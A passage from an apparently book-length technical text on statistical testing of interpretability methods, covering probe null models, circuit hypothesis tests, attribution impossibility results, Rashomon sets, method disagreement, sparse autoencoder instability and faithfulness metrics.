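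The formula is the same as in the conditional randomisation test, with random networks in place of artificial columns, so the smallest possible p-value is again $1/(B+1)$. With $B=20$ this is $1/21=0.048$, so 20 null models are enough to reject at the 5% level.

The sentiment probe classified 87% of new sentences correctly. If probes on 20 random networks score between 62% and 71%, $p$ is $1/21=0.048$. If one of them reached 87%, $p$ would be $2/21=0.095$. The false-positive rate is correct for any number of random networks $B$, but with $B=20$, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if no probe on a random network reaches 87%.

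Testing 12 layers with Bonferroni's correction would take at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes fewer, because it is a single test. It still accounts for the analyst's choice of the best layer, since she makes the same choice in every random network.

The same researchers ran three probing experiments, each with $B=100$. In the first, they trained linear probes on BERT's activations for 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes did far better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks. BERT's lead over the random networks was larger in the later layers.

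The second experiment looked at parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in 500 sentences. Compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, the results matched earlier research, with the highest accuracy in the middle layers. Compared with random networks, only the results for the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller.

For the third, they repeated part of a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that had found linear representations of space in language models. The probe predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. In pythia-160m, a small open model, the raw *embeddings* (the vectors that represent the words before any processing) already accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, an $R^2$ of 0.45. The null models kept these embeddings and randomised everything after them, which lowered $R^2$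 to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the final ones they were about 25 standard deviations above the null, a figure that is large mostly because the random networks differ so little from one another. The model learns something about geography beyond its embeddings, but the embeddings alone account for most of what the probe finds.

Both models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments are more useful as examples of how to test a claim than as evidence about what today's language models represent. The same tests are feasible for larger models because most null models require no retraining.

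### What a failure to reject leaves open

The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Bordt and colleagues list this inference among the standard misreadings of statistics, since failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. The test may have been weak. The probe had to fit 768 weights, one for each activation in a BERT layer, to about 900 training sentences at a time, and a noisy probe can miss much of what a layer contains. The upward trend in the later layers also suggests that a test with more sentences might have rejected the null hypothesis.

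The outer layers may still contain grammatical information, despite the part-of-speech result. Much of this information is available from the words themselves and survives the passage through random layers. The test measures what the trained network adds to that, so a layer that contains a lot of this information may still add nothing.

Each null model removes something different, so the choice of null determines what a rejection means.

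| Null model | What stays the same | What a rejection rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The probe's accuracy is luck |
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Any network of this design would do as well |
| Random layers after trained embeddings | The learned word vectors | The word vectors are enough |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | The other blocks are enough |
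| Randomly rotated activations | All distances between activations | Single neurons are no more meaningful than arbitrary directions |
| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by then | Later training added nothing |

An unsuitable null can make a test meaningless. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change an ordinary linear probe's accuracy, because training rotates its weights to match. The accuracy would be the same for every null model, and $p$ would always be 1. Rotation is a good choice for testing a claim that one particular neuron detects sentiment.

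For place names, how impressive the finding looks depends on how strict the null is. The raw embeddings are vectors looked up in a table, one for each word or word fragment, before the network has computed anything with them. They still beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations, so a large margin over guessing is not by itself strong evidence of a world model.

### Is this circuit better than a random one?

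A claim about a circuit needs a different kind of null model, a random part of the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to test six published circuits. Two were synthetic. They came from networks that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained language models. One of these, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

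A circuit here is a set of connections between the network's components. To run it alone, the researchers overwrite every other connection with its activation on an altered input, such as the same sentence with 1901 instead of 1973. They first applied three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
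- *Independence*: once the circuit is switched off, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from those.

The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. Of the two circuits from toy models, the one for *induction*, which continues a repeated pattern, passed independence and minimality, and the one that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three. About half the connections in one of them, the circuit for years, could be removed without making it less faithful to the model.

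In all three tests, however, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject. With few enough inputs, any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. The equivalence test also measures only how often the circuit outscores the full model, not by how much. It would therefore reject a circuit that always scored slightly below the full model but pass one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest.

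Two more flexible tests presume that the circuit fails unless the data show otherwise. In the *sufficiency* test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. Rejecting this at the 5% level requires the circuit to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. All four discovered circuits beat random ones, and the two from GPT-2 small did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model. This suggests that the four circuits are not arbitrary pieces of the network, though they are far from ideal.

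The *partial necessity* test compares the damage from switching off the circuit with the damage from switching off a random one. Switching off any of the four circuits did more damage than switching off an equally large part of the remaining network. But switching off either GPT-2 circuit also did more damage than switching off the entire model. This anomaly disappeared when the researchers overwrote connections with zeros instead of activations from altered inputs, so the damage from removing a circuit is not by itself a reliable measure of the circuit's quality.

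If a circuit outperforms a random circuit from the same trained network, that shows it matters more for the task than other parts of the network, but not that training created a mechanism there. Testing for a learned mechanism also requires a comparison with a random network. Méloux and colleagues cite research in which circuit searches and related causal methods also found explanations in networks with random weights.

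### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

A method can pass every randomisation test and still be useless for a particular question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test about the model. For example, a user sees the attribution score for blood pressure and has to decide whether slightly higher blood pressure would raise the patient's predicted risk.

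Their main theorem applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the question is about the model's behaviour close to the input, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way there and differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

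For example, two models could predict risk from blood pressure alone. Both predict a risk of 0.30 for a patient at 140 mmHg and an average risk of 0.10 over the population. At 140 mmHg, predicted risk is rising with blood pressure in the first model but falling in the second, where it peaked at 135. Because blood pressure is the only feature, completeness requires its SHAP value to be $0.30-0.10=0.20$ in both models.

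Any rule for turning the score into an answer must treat the two models alike. If it says "rising" with probability $q$ when the score is 0.20, it is right about the first model with probability $q$ and wrong about the second with the same probability. In general, the theorem gives

$$\text{power}\le\text{false-positive rate},$$

where the power is the lowest over all models for which the claim is true, and the false-positive rate is the highest over all models for which it is false. A user who accepts 5% false positives is guaranteed no more than 5% true ones, and would do as well by ignoring the score and guessing.

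The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a rich class contains models on which the method fails, but not how often hospitals or laboratories train such models. The score of 0.20 still correctly measures how far the prediction lies above the average, and an analyst could put a valid confidence interval around it.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient gives the slope at 140 mmHg directly, though it can mislead about larger changes. Once the question is concrete, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply running the model on the altered inputs. Predictions at 141, 145 and 150 mmHg would answer the question without any attribution.

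### Choosing the model to get the explanation

Selective reporting is an old problem in statistics. One form is *p-hacking*, which means trying many analyses and publishing the one with the lowest p-value. In 2024, Rahul Sharma and co-authors described a counterpart for explanations, *X-hacking*, in which an analyst searches through models that predict about equally well for one whose explanation supports the desired conclusion. Automated machine learning software makes this search easy because it can train many models in a single run.

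Suppose a bank wants to report that gender is not among its credit model's five most important features, and that this is true of only one in 20 acceptable models. If the bank trains 40 models independently, the chance of finding at least one that suits it is

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87 .$$

Bonferroni's correction does not help here, because there is no false discovery to correct. The published scores are true of the published model, and a confidence interval from new test data would confirm them. But they give the reader the false impression that such a model is typical. The remedy is to report how the importance of gender varies across all 40 models, or to set the rule for choosing a model before anyone sees an explanation.

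The analyst has the same freedom in producing the explanation. Four baselines, three ways of smoothing and five layers give her 60 possible heat maps of one picture. If she tests each one, she can correct for 60 tests, but only if she reports them all.

*Preregistration*, which means publishing the research plan before seeing the results, makes that admission unnecessary. The practice spread in psychology after many of the field's findings failed to replicate, and Méloux and colleagues suggest it for interpretability. A plan for the sentiment probe would specify the network, the layers, the sentences, the measure of success, the null model and the correction for multiple tests.

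A plan cannot make a poor null model informative, and it would get in the way of exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. But a researcher who finds an unexpected pattern can write down the claim and test it on fresh inputs. With a language model, this often takes only another thousand sentences and an afternoon of computing, whereas brain scans require new volunteers.

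## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

More test data narrows the interval around an explanation's estimated accuracy, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit all the data equally well. Suppose two circuits each reproduce a network's output on all of 300 test inputs. The 95% upper limit on each circuit's error rate is then about 1%. If neither makes an error on 3,000 inputs, the limit drops to about 0.1%. The analyst can be more confident that each circuit is faithful, but still doesn't know which one to report.

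In the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, more data improve the estimate of each explanation's risk, but if two explanations tie for the lowest true risk, no sample can separate them. Bayes' rule makes the same point. If explanations $e_1$ and $e_2$ give the same probability to every possible record $T$ of the network's behaviour, then

$$\frac{P(e_1\mid T)}{P(e_2\mid T)}=\frac{P(e_1)}{P(e_2)} .$$

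An analyst who thought $e_1$ twice as plausible at the start will still think so after a million inputs.

### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1. So $Y$ always equals $X$, and either node alone would be enough to produce that output.

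There are four candidate circuits: the empty circuit, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$. To test one, the analyst sets every node outside it to 0 and compares the output with that of the full network. Testing $\{A\}$ sets $B=0$, so the output is $A$, which equals $X$. The same holds for $\{B\}$, and $\{A,B\}$ leaves the network unchanged, so all three are perfectly faithful. The empty circuit fails because it outputs 0 even when $X$ is 1.

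Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates $\{A,B\}$ but leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. No other rule that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can break the tie, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged.

Separate interventions on $A$ and $B$ do distinguish the explanations. If the analyst forces $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit $\{B\}$ doesn't contain $A$, so it still predicts $Y=X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. The table gives the share of wrong predictions when $X$ is 0 and 1 equally often.

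| Circuit | No intervention | $A$ set to 0 | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\{A,B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only $\{A,B\}$ is correct on every question. An analyst who only switched off one node at a time and watched the network's output would have concluded that neither node matters, because each still carries the signal when the other is set to 0.

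Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. But the explanation singled out here is the entire inside of the network, which is correct but simplifies nothing. Circuits are useful because they leave things out, and every new intervention may lower their score for something they left out. In a large network, redundant pathways may also be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

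### Underspecification and overdetermination

The two-pathway network is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several mechanisms each suffice for the same behaviour. Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods such as circuit discovery. The remedy is to ask more questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

*Underspecification* means that many explanations fit the same observations, as with the hospital file that records blood pressure in both mmHg and kilopascals. It mainly affects purely observational methods, such as probes. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. If the analyst puts both columns on the same scale and penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, the only solution is to split the weight evenly between them. However, the even split is a result of the penalty and not evidence about patients.

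### Many models with the same accuracy

Importance scores multiply even without any question about a network's inside, because very different models can predict equally well. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting how much importance varies over all the good models. They start from a class of models $\mathcal F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and define the *Rashomon set* as

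$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ E[L(f)]\le E[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\epsilon\big\}.$$

A model's *reliance* on a feature, $MR(f)$, is a ratio version of permutation importance, the loss after shuffling the feature divided by the loss before. *Model class reliance* is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set, from its lowest value to its highest.

In the hospital file, a model that uses only the kilopascal column has a reliance of 1 on the mmHg column, which means it does not rely on that column. A model that uses only the mmHg column may rely on it heavily, and the range includes both values.

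Their main application was COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for courts in the United States. Its formula is secret, but the scores of many defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible regression models to the violence scores of 3,373 defendants and kept the models whose loss was within about 10% of the reference model's. Shuffling race and sex together across defendants multiplied these models' loss by 1.00 to 1.56, so at least one good model ignores both. Shuffling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied the loss by 1.77 to 3.61. The researchers concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score.

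The bootstrap widens the interval for race and sex to between 1.00 and 1.73. Data on more defendants would reduce the extra width above 1.56, which is due to sampling, but would not close the gap between 1.00 and 1.56, which comes from real differences between good models.

The conclusion about COMPAS also assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. The analysis counts prior offences as a legitimate feature, although the researchers warn that arrest rates may not reflect true crime rates in every group. If race influences COMPAS through the number of prior offences, that influence appears in the second range, not the first.

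Fisher and colleagues simulated a model class that was too narrow by fitting straight-line models to data with an increasingly curved relationship. They then checked whether their intervals contained the true function's reliance. Intervals for model class reliance were two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals and still worked at moderate curvature, where the ordinary ones began to fail. With stronger curvature both failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

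A range gives only the extremes, and it depends on the tolerance, which has no natural value. For simple classes of models, researchers can list every good model and count how often each feature appears. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) did this for 2,003 rule sets fitted to COMPAS data, and found that a sample of 400 gave nearly the same frequencies. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) warns that importance measures over a Rashomon set can themselves be unstable. For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues left even computing the range as an open problem.

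Having many good models can also be useful. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) suggests using the freedom to choose among them to pick one that doesn't rely on race or gender, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The same freedom allows X-hacking, so readers need to know the rule used to choose the model.

### Many methods for one model

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods contradict each other on the same prediction. Nearly all said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. They instead compare which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign.

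The researchers turned these criteria into six measures of agreement. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common, while *rank agreement* counts only the shared features that both methods rank in the same position. They then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs.

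For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

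Some of the measures need to be compared with chance. If two methods each picked five of seven features at random, they would share about 3.6 of their five on average, so a feature agreement of 0.71 on the COMPAS data is no better than chance. When each method picks 11 of about 44 words, the agreement expected by chance is 0.25.

In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which is the confirmation bias that Klein and colleagues feared. In the paper's best-known result, 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That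 is 12 of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 96%.

Disagreement between methods is a weaker form of the problem than a tie between circuits, because the methods often have different estimands. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement across the two pairs was poor. In a linear model, this pattern follows from the definitions. The first two methods return the coefficient $\beta_j$, and the other two return $\beta_j x_j$ if Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zero. Each method can be exactly right about its own quantity, so an analyst can resolve the disagreement by specifying which quantity she wants. If two methods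 are supposed to estimate the same quantity and they conflict, at least one is wrong.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree on it. This spares users the confusion, but it weakens agreement as evidence, because two methods don't confirm each other when the model was trained to make them agree.

### Many circuits in one network

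In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for overdetermination in trained networks rather than in ones designed to have it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

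They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out each step. They tested each match with an *interchange intervention*, in which the analyst runs the network on one input, gives some neurons the activations they had on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, which helped to settle the two-pathway example, is an intervention of this kind. In the XOR network, 159 different ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons passed the test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

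Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

These totals probably overstate the practical problem. Many of the circuits are likely to overlap, since adding a neuron that makes no difference can leave a perfect circuit perfect, as adding $B$ to $\{A\}$ does. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so an explanation has little behaviour to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, and a language model performs far more tasks than that.

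Scale alone doesn't seem to remove the problem, however. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but about half the connections in the published GPT-2 circuit for processing years turned out to be unnecessary, so several versions of that circuit could work too.

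### Many dictionaries for the same activations

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to break a network's activations into understandable parts. It approximates each vector of activations $h$ by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i e_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $e_i$ are the directions, and nearly all the strengths $z_i$ are zero for any given word. Researchers call each direction a *feature* and label it by the text that activates it. Some hoped to list every feature in a model this way, and so to verify, for instance, that it never lies. Such a list would have to come out the same every time.

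In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. The autoencoders shared 30% of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and 42% of 32,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a plausible label doesn't show that a feature will reappear under another seed.

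An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), called training robust after comparing two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results to smaller dictionaries and an older design, which they also found to be more stable. Overlap between seeds rose with longer training but fell as the dictionary grew, which casts doubt on the hope that a large enough dictionary will be complete. More data may not solve the problem either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features.

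Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears across runs. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Deleting them did little harm, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

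The unstable features of one run also occupied nearly the same region of activation space as those of another. Many different pairs of directions can describe the same points in a plane, and something similar seems to happen here. The region is identifiable even though the individual directions within it are not. A single unstable feature therefore mostly reflects the random seed, but claims about the region can still hold after retraining. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and doesn't show how large the unstable group would be in a current model.

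### What to do with the survivors

When several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. This is easy for importance scores, since a range takes two numbers. But 45,000 interpretations of an XOR network are too many to read, so a report would have to state what they have in common. Without interventions, researchers should report that either node in the two-pathway network suffices.

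Gerasimov and colleagues do something similar for autoencoders. They pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, this dictionary reconstructs the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But a feature that reappears may not be real, because all the runs use the same architecture and favor sparse sums, and a distortion caused by either would reappear every time.

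Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, and doing the same with circuits is reasonable. But Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Under Bayes' rule, when explanations fit equally well, any preference between them comes entirely from the prior, so an analyst who chooses by simplicity should present the choice as an assumption.

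Realists reply that a network does run one particular algorithm, and that failing to find it only means the experiments were too weak. The two-pathway example supports them, since better questions did lead to a single answer. Researchers can also overwrite any activation in a network as often as they like, an advantage neuroscientists lack. But interchange interventions are already among the strictest tests in use, and 159 placements passed them in a network with six hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of a network's internal states and justify whatever it omits. Until such a criterion leaves only one explanation for a trained network, realists have a research programme but little evidence that better interventions will find the true algorithm.

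A pragmatist could accept several explanations, which is reasonable as long as they agree on everything the user will do with them. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ agree on every undisturbed input, so either will do for forecasting the output. But if an engineer knows only about $\{A\}$ and deletes $A$ to stop the network from ever outputting 1, the network will still output 1 through $B$.

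## How can an explanation be judged when the right answer is unknown?

When the engineer deletes $A$, the network still outputs 1, so she at least learns that her explanation was incomplete. Most heat maps and importance scores have no correct answer to compare them with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the outcome fits the explanation. To learn whether a faithful explanation also helps anyone, researchers have to study people who have decisions to make.

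### Deleting what matters

The most common test deletes features in order of importance. Suppose a model gives a CT scan a cancer probability of 0.90. The analyst blackens the 10% of pixels that a heat map ranks highest, records the new output, blackens the next 10%, and so on. With one heat map the outputs are 0.90, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.35. With another they are 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10, which average 0.58. The first map gets the better score because the output falls faster. The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

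A scan with black patches is unlike anything in the training data, however, so the output may fall because the model reacts to the patches themselves. The hospital file that records blood pressure in two units shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the model's predicted risk is

$$f=0.10+0.05\,k+0.10\,(b_1-b_2),$$

where $k$ is kidney impairment and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two blood pressure columns, all rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two columns always agree, so the last term is zero for every real patient. Training therefore gives no reason to change its coefficient, which could simply be left over from the random starting weights.

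A patient with a value of 1 in all three columns has a predicted risk of 0.15. Replacing the kidney value with the average lowers the predicted risk by 0.05, but replacing the first blood pressure value, $b_1$, lowers it by 0.10. The deletion test therefore gives a better score to an explanation that ranks $b_1$ above the kidney value, although the model's predictions for real patients depend only on the kidney value. The larger drop doesn't explain any actual prediction, because it comes from a record whose two blood pressure values contradict each other.

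Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by including inputs with random deletions in the training data. In 2019, Sara Hooker and co-authors proposed a different remedy, remove-and-retrain. The analyst deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the damaged test images resemble its training data. In the hospital example, a model retrained without $b_1$ predicts as well as before, so the method correctly identifies the column as dispensable.

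But after retraining, a feature with a close substitute can look unimportant even if the original model relied on it heavily. The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the class, as the highlighting could in Jacovi and Goldberg's text classifiers, which keeps accuracy high even if the deleted pixels were important. The test also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 17 explanation methods at five levels of deletion requires training 85 new networks, even with one random seed for each.

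### Infidelity and sensitivity

Chih-Kuan Yeh and co-authors proposed two more measures in 2019. *Infidelity* treats the scores as predictions of what will happen when the input changes. In a simple version, the analyst removes a random set of features $R$, adds up their scores and compares the sum with the actual drop in the output:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity}=E_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in R}\phi_j-\big(f(x)-f(x_{-R})\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

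In the earlier Shapley example, a patient had a predicted risk of 0.32. Removing blood pressure lowers it by 0.12, removing age lowers it by 0.16, and removing both lowers it by 0.22. The Shapley values were 0.09 for blood pressure and 0.13 for age, so they are off by 0.03 for each single removal and exactly right for the double removal. If all three removals are equally likely, the infidelity is 0.0006. Scores of 0.10 and 0.14 have a lower infidelity, 0.0004, because they are off by 0.02 for each of the three removals.

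The Shapley values do worse here only because the metric weights the three removals equally. If it gave the double removal far more weight than the others, the best scores would be almost exactly the Shapley values, 0.09 and 0.13. So anyone who chooses a version of this metric also chooses an estimand, often without noticing.

*Sensitivity* measures how much the explanation can change when the input changes slightly:

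$$\mathrm{Sensitivity}=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| .$$

A low value on this measure is supposed to be good, but a heat map that never changes also scores well, as it does on the transformation tests that Klein and colleagues proposed. A high value can also be correct. If a decision tree splits patients at a blood pressure of 140 mmHg, faithful explanations for patients at 139 and 141 should differ.

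### Twenty metrics, seventeen methods

Researchers who test a new explanation method usually pick one or two such metrics, and the result can depend on which they pick. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, the benchmark that Klein, El-Assady, Jäger and colleagues built after their 2022 proposal, measures how much the choice matters. It covers images (both photographs and medical images), three-dimensional scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. Three datasets and three network designs for each type of data, together with the 17 methods and 20 metrics, gave 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes, and three measure complexity, meaning how concise the map is.

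Faithfulness metrics can disagree widely even when they implement the same idea. Occlusion is a method that covers one patch of an image at a time and records the drop in the output. On images, it ranks third of 17 when the metric deletes whole regions in order of importance, but 16th when the metric deletes single pixels. Occlusion probably does better on the first metric because it also works with patches.

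For each method, the researchers also tested whether the metrics' rankings varied significantly less than random rankings would. On images, the rankings did in a large majority of cases for three methods based on Shapley values, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion and three other methods. The researchers tested at the 10% level, so random rankings would have passed about 10% of the time. With as few as three metrics per criterion, though, the test can easily miss real agreement, so the metrics may also have agreed in some of the cases that didn't pass.

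Metrics can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The three complexity metrics agreed closely, and they rated Grad-CAM's maps as complex, although these maps looked more localised and less noisy than most to the researchers. All three treat every pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other. The researchers concluded that the metrics may be unsuitable for large images.

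Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, but it ranked last on all three complexity metrics for images. None of the 18 earlier studies the researchers compared had examined it. They recommend it as a first choice, but their ranking is only relative, so the best of the 17 methods could still be unfaithful. They also advise reporting the spread of a method's ranks across metrics alongside its average rank. This is sensible, but averaging metrics with different targets doesn't define a single target for the average.

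Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that there is still no standard for judging explanations that applies across settings. They add that deletion scores can depend on which class the model predicted, and can contradict scores based on known locations of the important features.

### Data with a known answer

Researchers can avoid indirect metrics by simulating data in which they decide which features matter. Wilming and colleagues did this in the 2023 study that warned about the clinician and the suppressor variable. They generated 8-by-8-pixel images in two classes. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, and random noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the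 class, but a classifier could use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets at each of five signal strengths and compared the explanations with the pixels that contained signal. Their main measure was the chance that a pixel with signal gets a higher absolute score than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect explanation. Without signal, every method was at chance. As the signal strengthened, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The activation pattern and three related methods came close to 1.

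This test fairly measures whether a method can find features associated with the class, but not whether the method is faithful to the classifier. The classifiers did use the upper right corner, so a method that highlighted it described them correctly. The activation pattern is a covariance, so it was bound to do well on a test that defines importance as association. PatternNet, another of the best-performing methods, produced maps for single images that barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

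It is also unclear how far such results transfer to real data. In the simulation, the signal is always in the same place and a linear model is the best possible classifier, whereas tumours vary in position and shape. Knowing the signal also doesn't show what a particular model relies on. If two pixels carry the same information and the network uses only one, an explanation that omits the other is faithful but looks incomplete. Wilming and colleagues partly allow for this with a second measure, which depends mainly on the highest-scoring pixels and so is little affected by omissions. Failures probably transfer better than successes, because there is no obvious reason why a method that highlights irrelevant pixels in a linear model with 64 inputs would stop doing so in a deep network.

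Bordt and colleagues deny that a benchmark can establish what a score means, but they accept benchmarks as a way to study how methods behave, much as statisticians use simulations. They also prefer a shared benchmark to a separate metric for every new method. Their objection holds for the choice of estimand. Region deletion and the 8-by-8 images can favour different methods because they define importance differently, and more test cases would not settle which definition a doctor needs. Once someone has chosen the definition, however, statisticians use simulation to find out whether an estimator works.

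### Does a more correct explanation help people?

Researchers who improve a faithfulness score usually assume that this will help users understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption with 200 people, each of whom saw curves of 200 points. Most of each curve was a random walk, but a stretch of 30 points contained an added peak or valley. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to find the right stretch.

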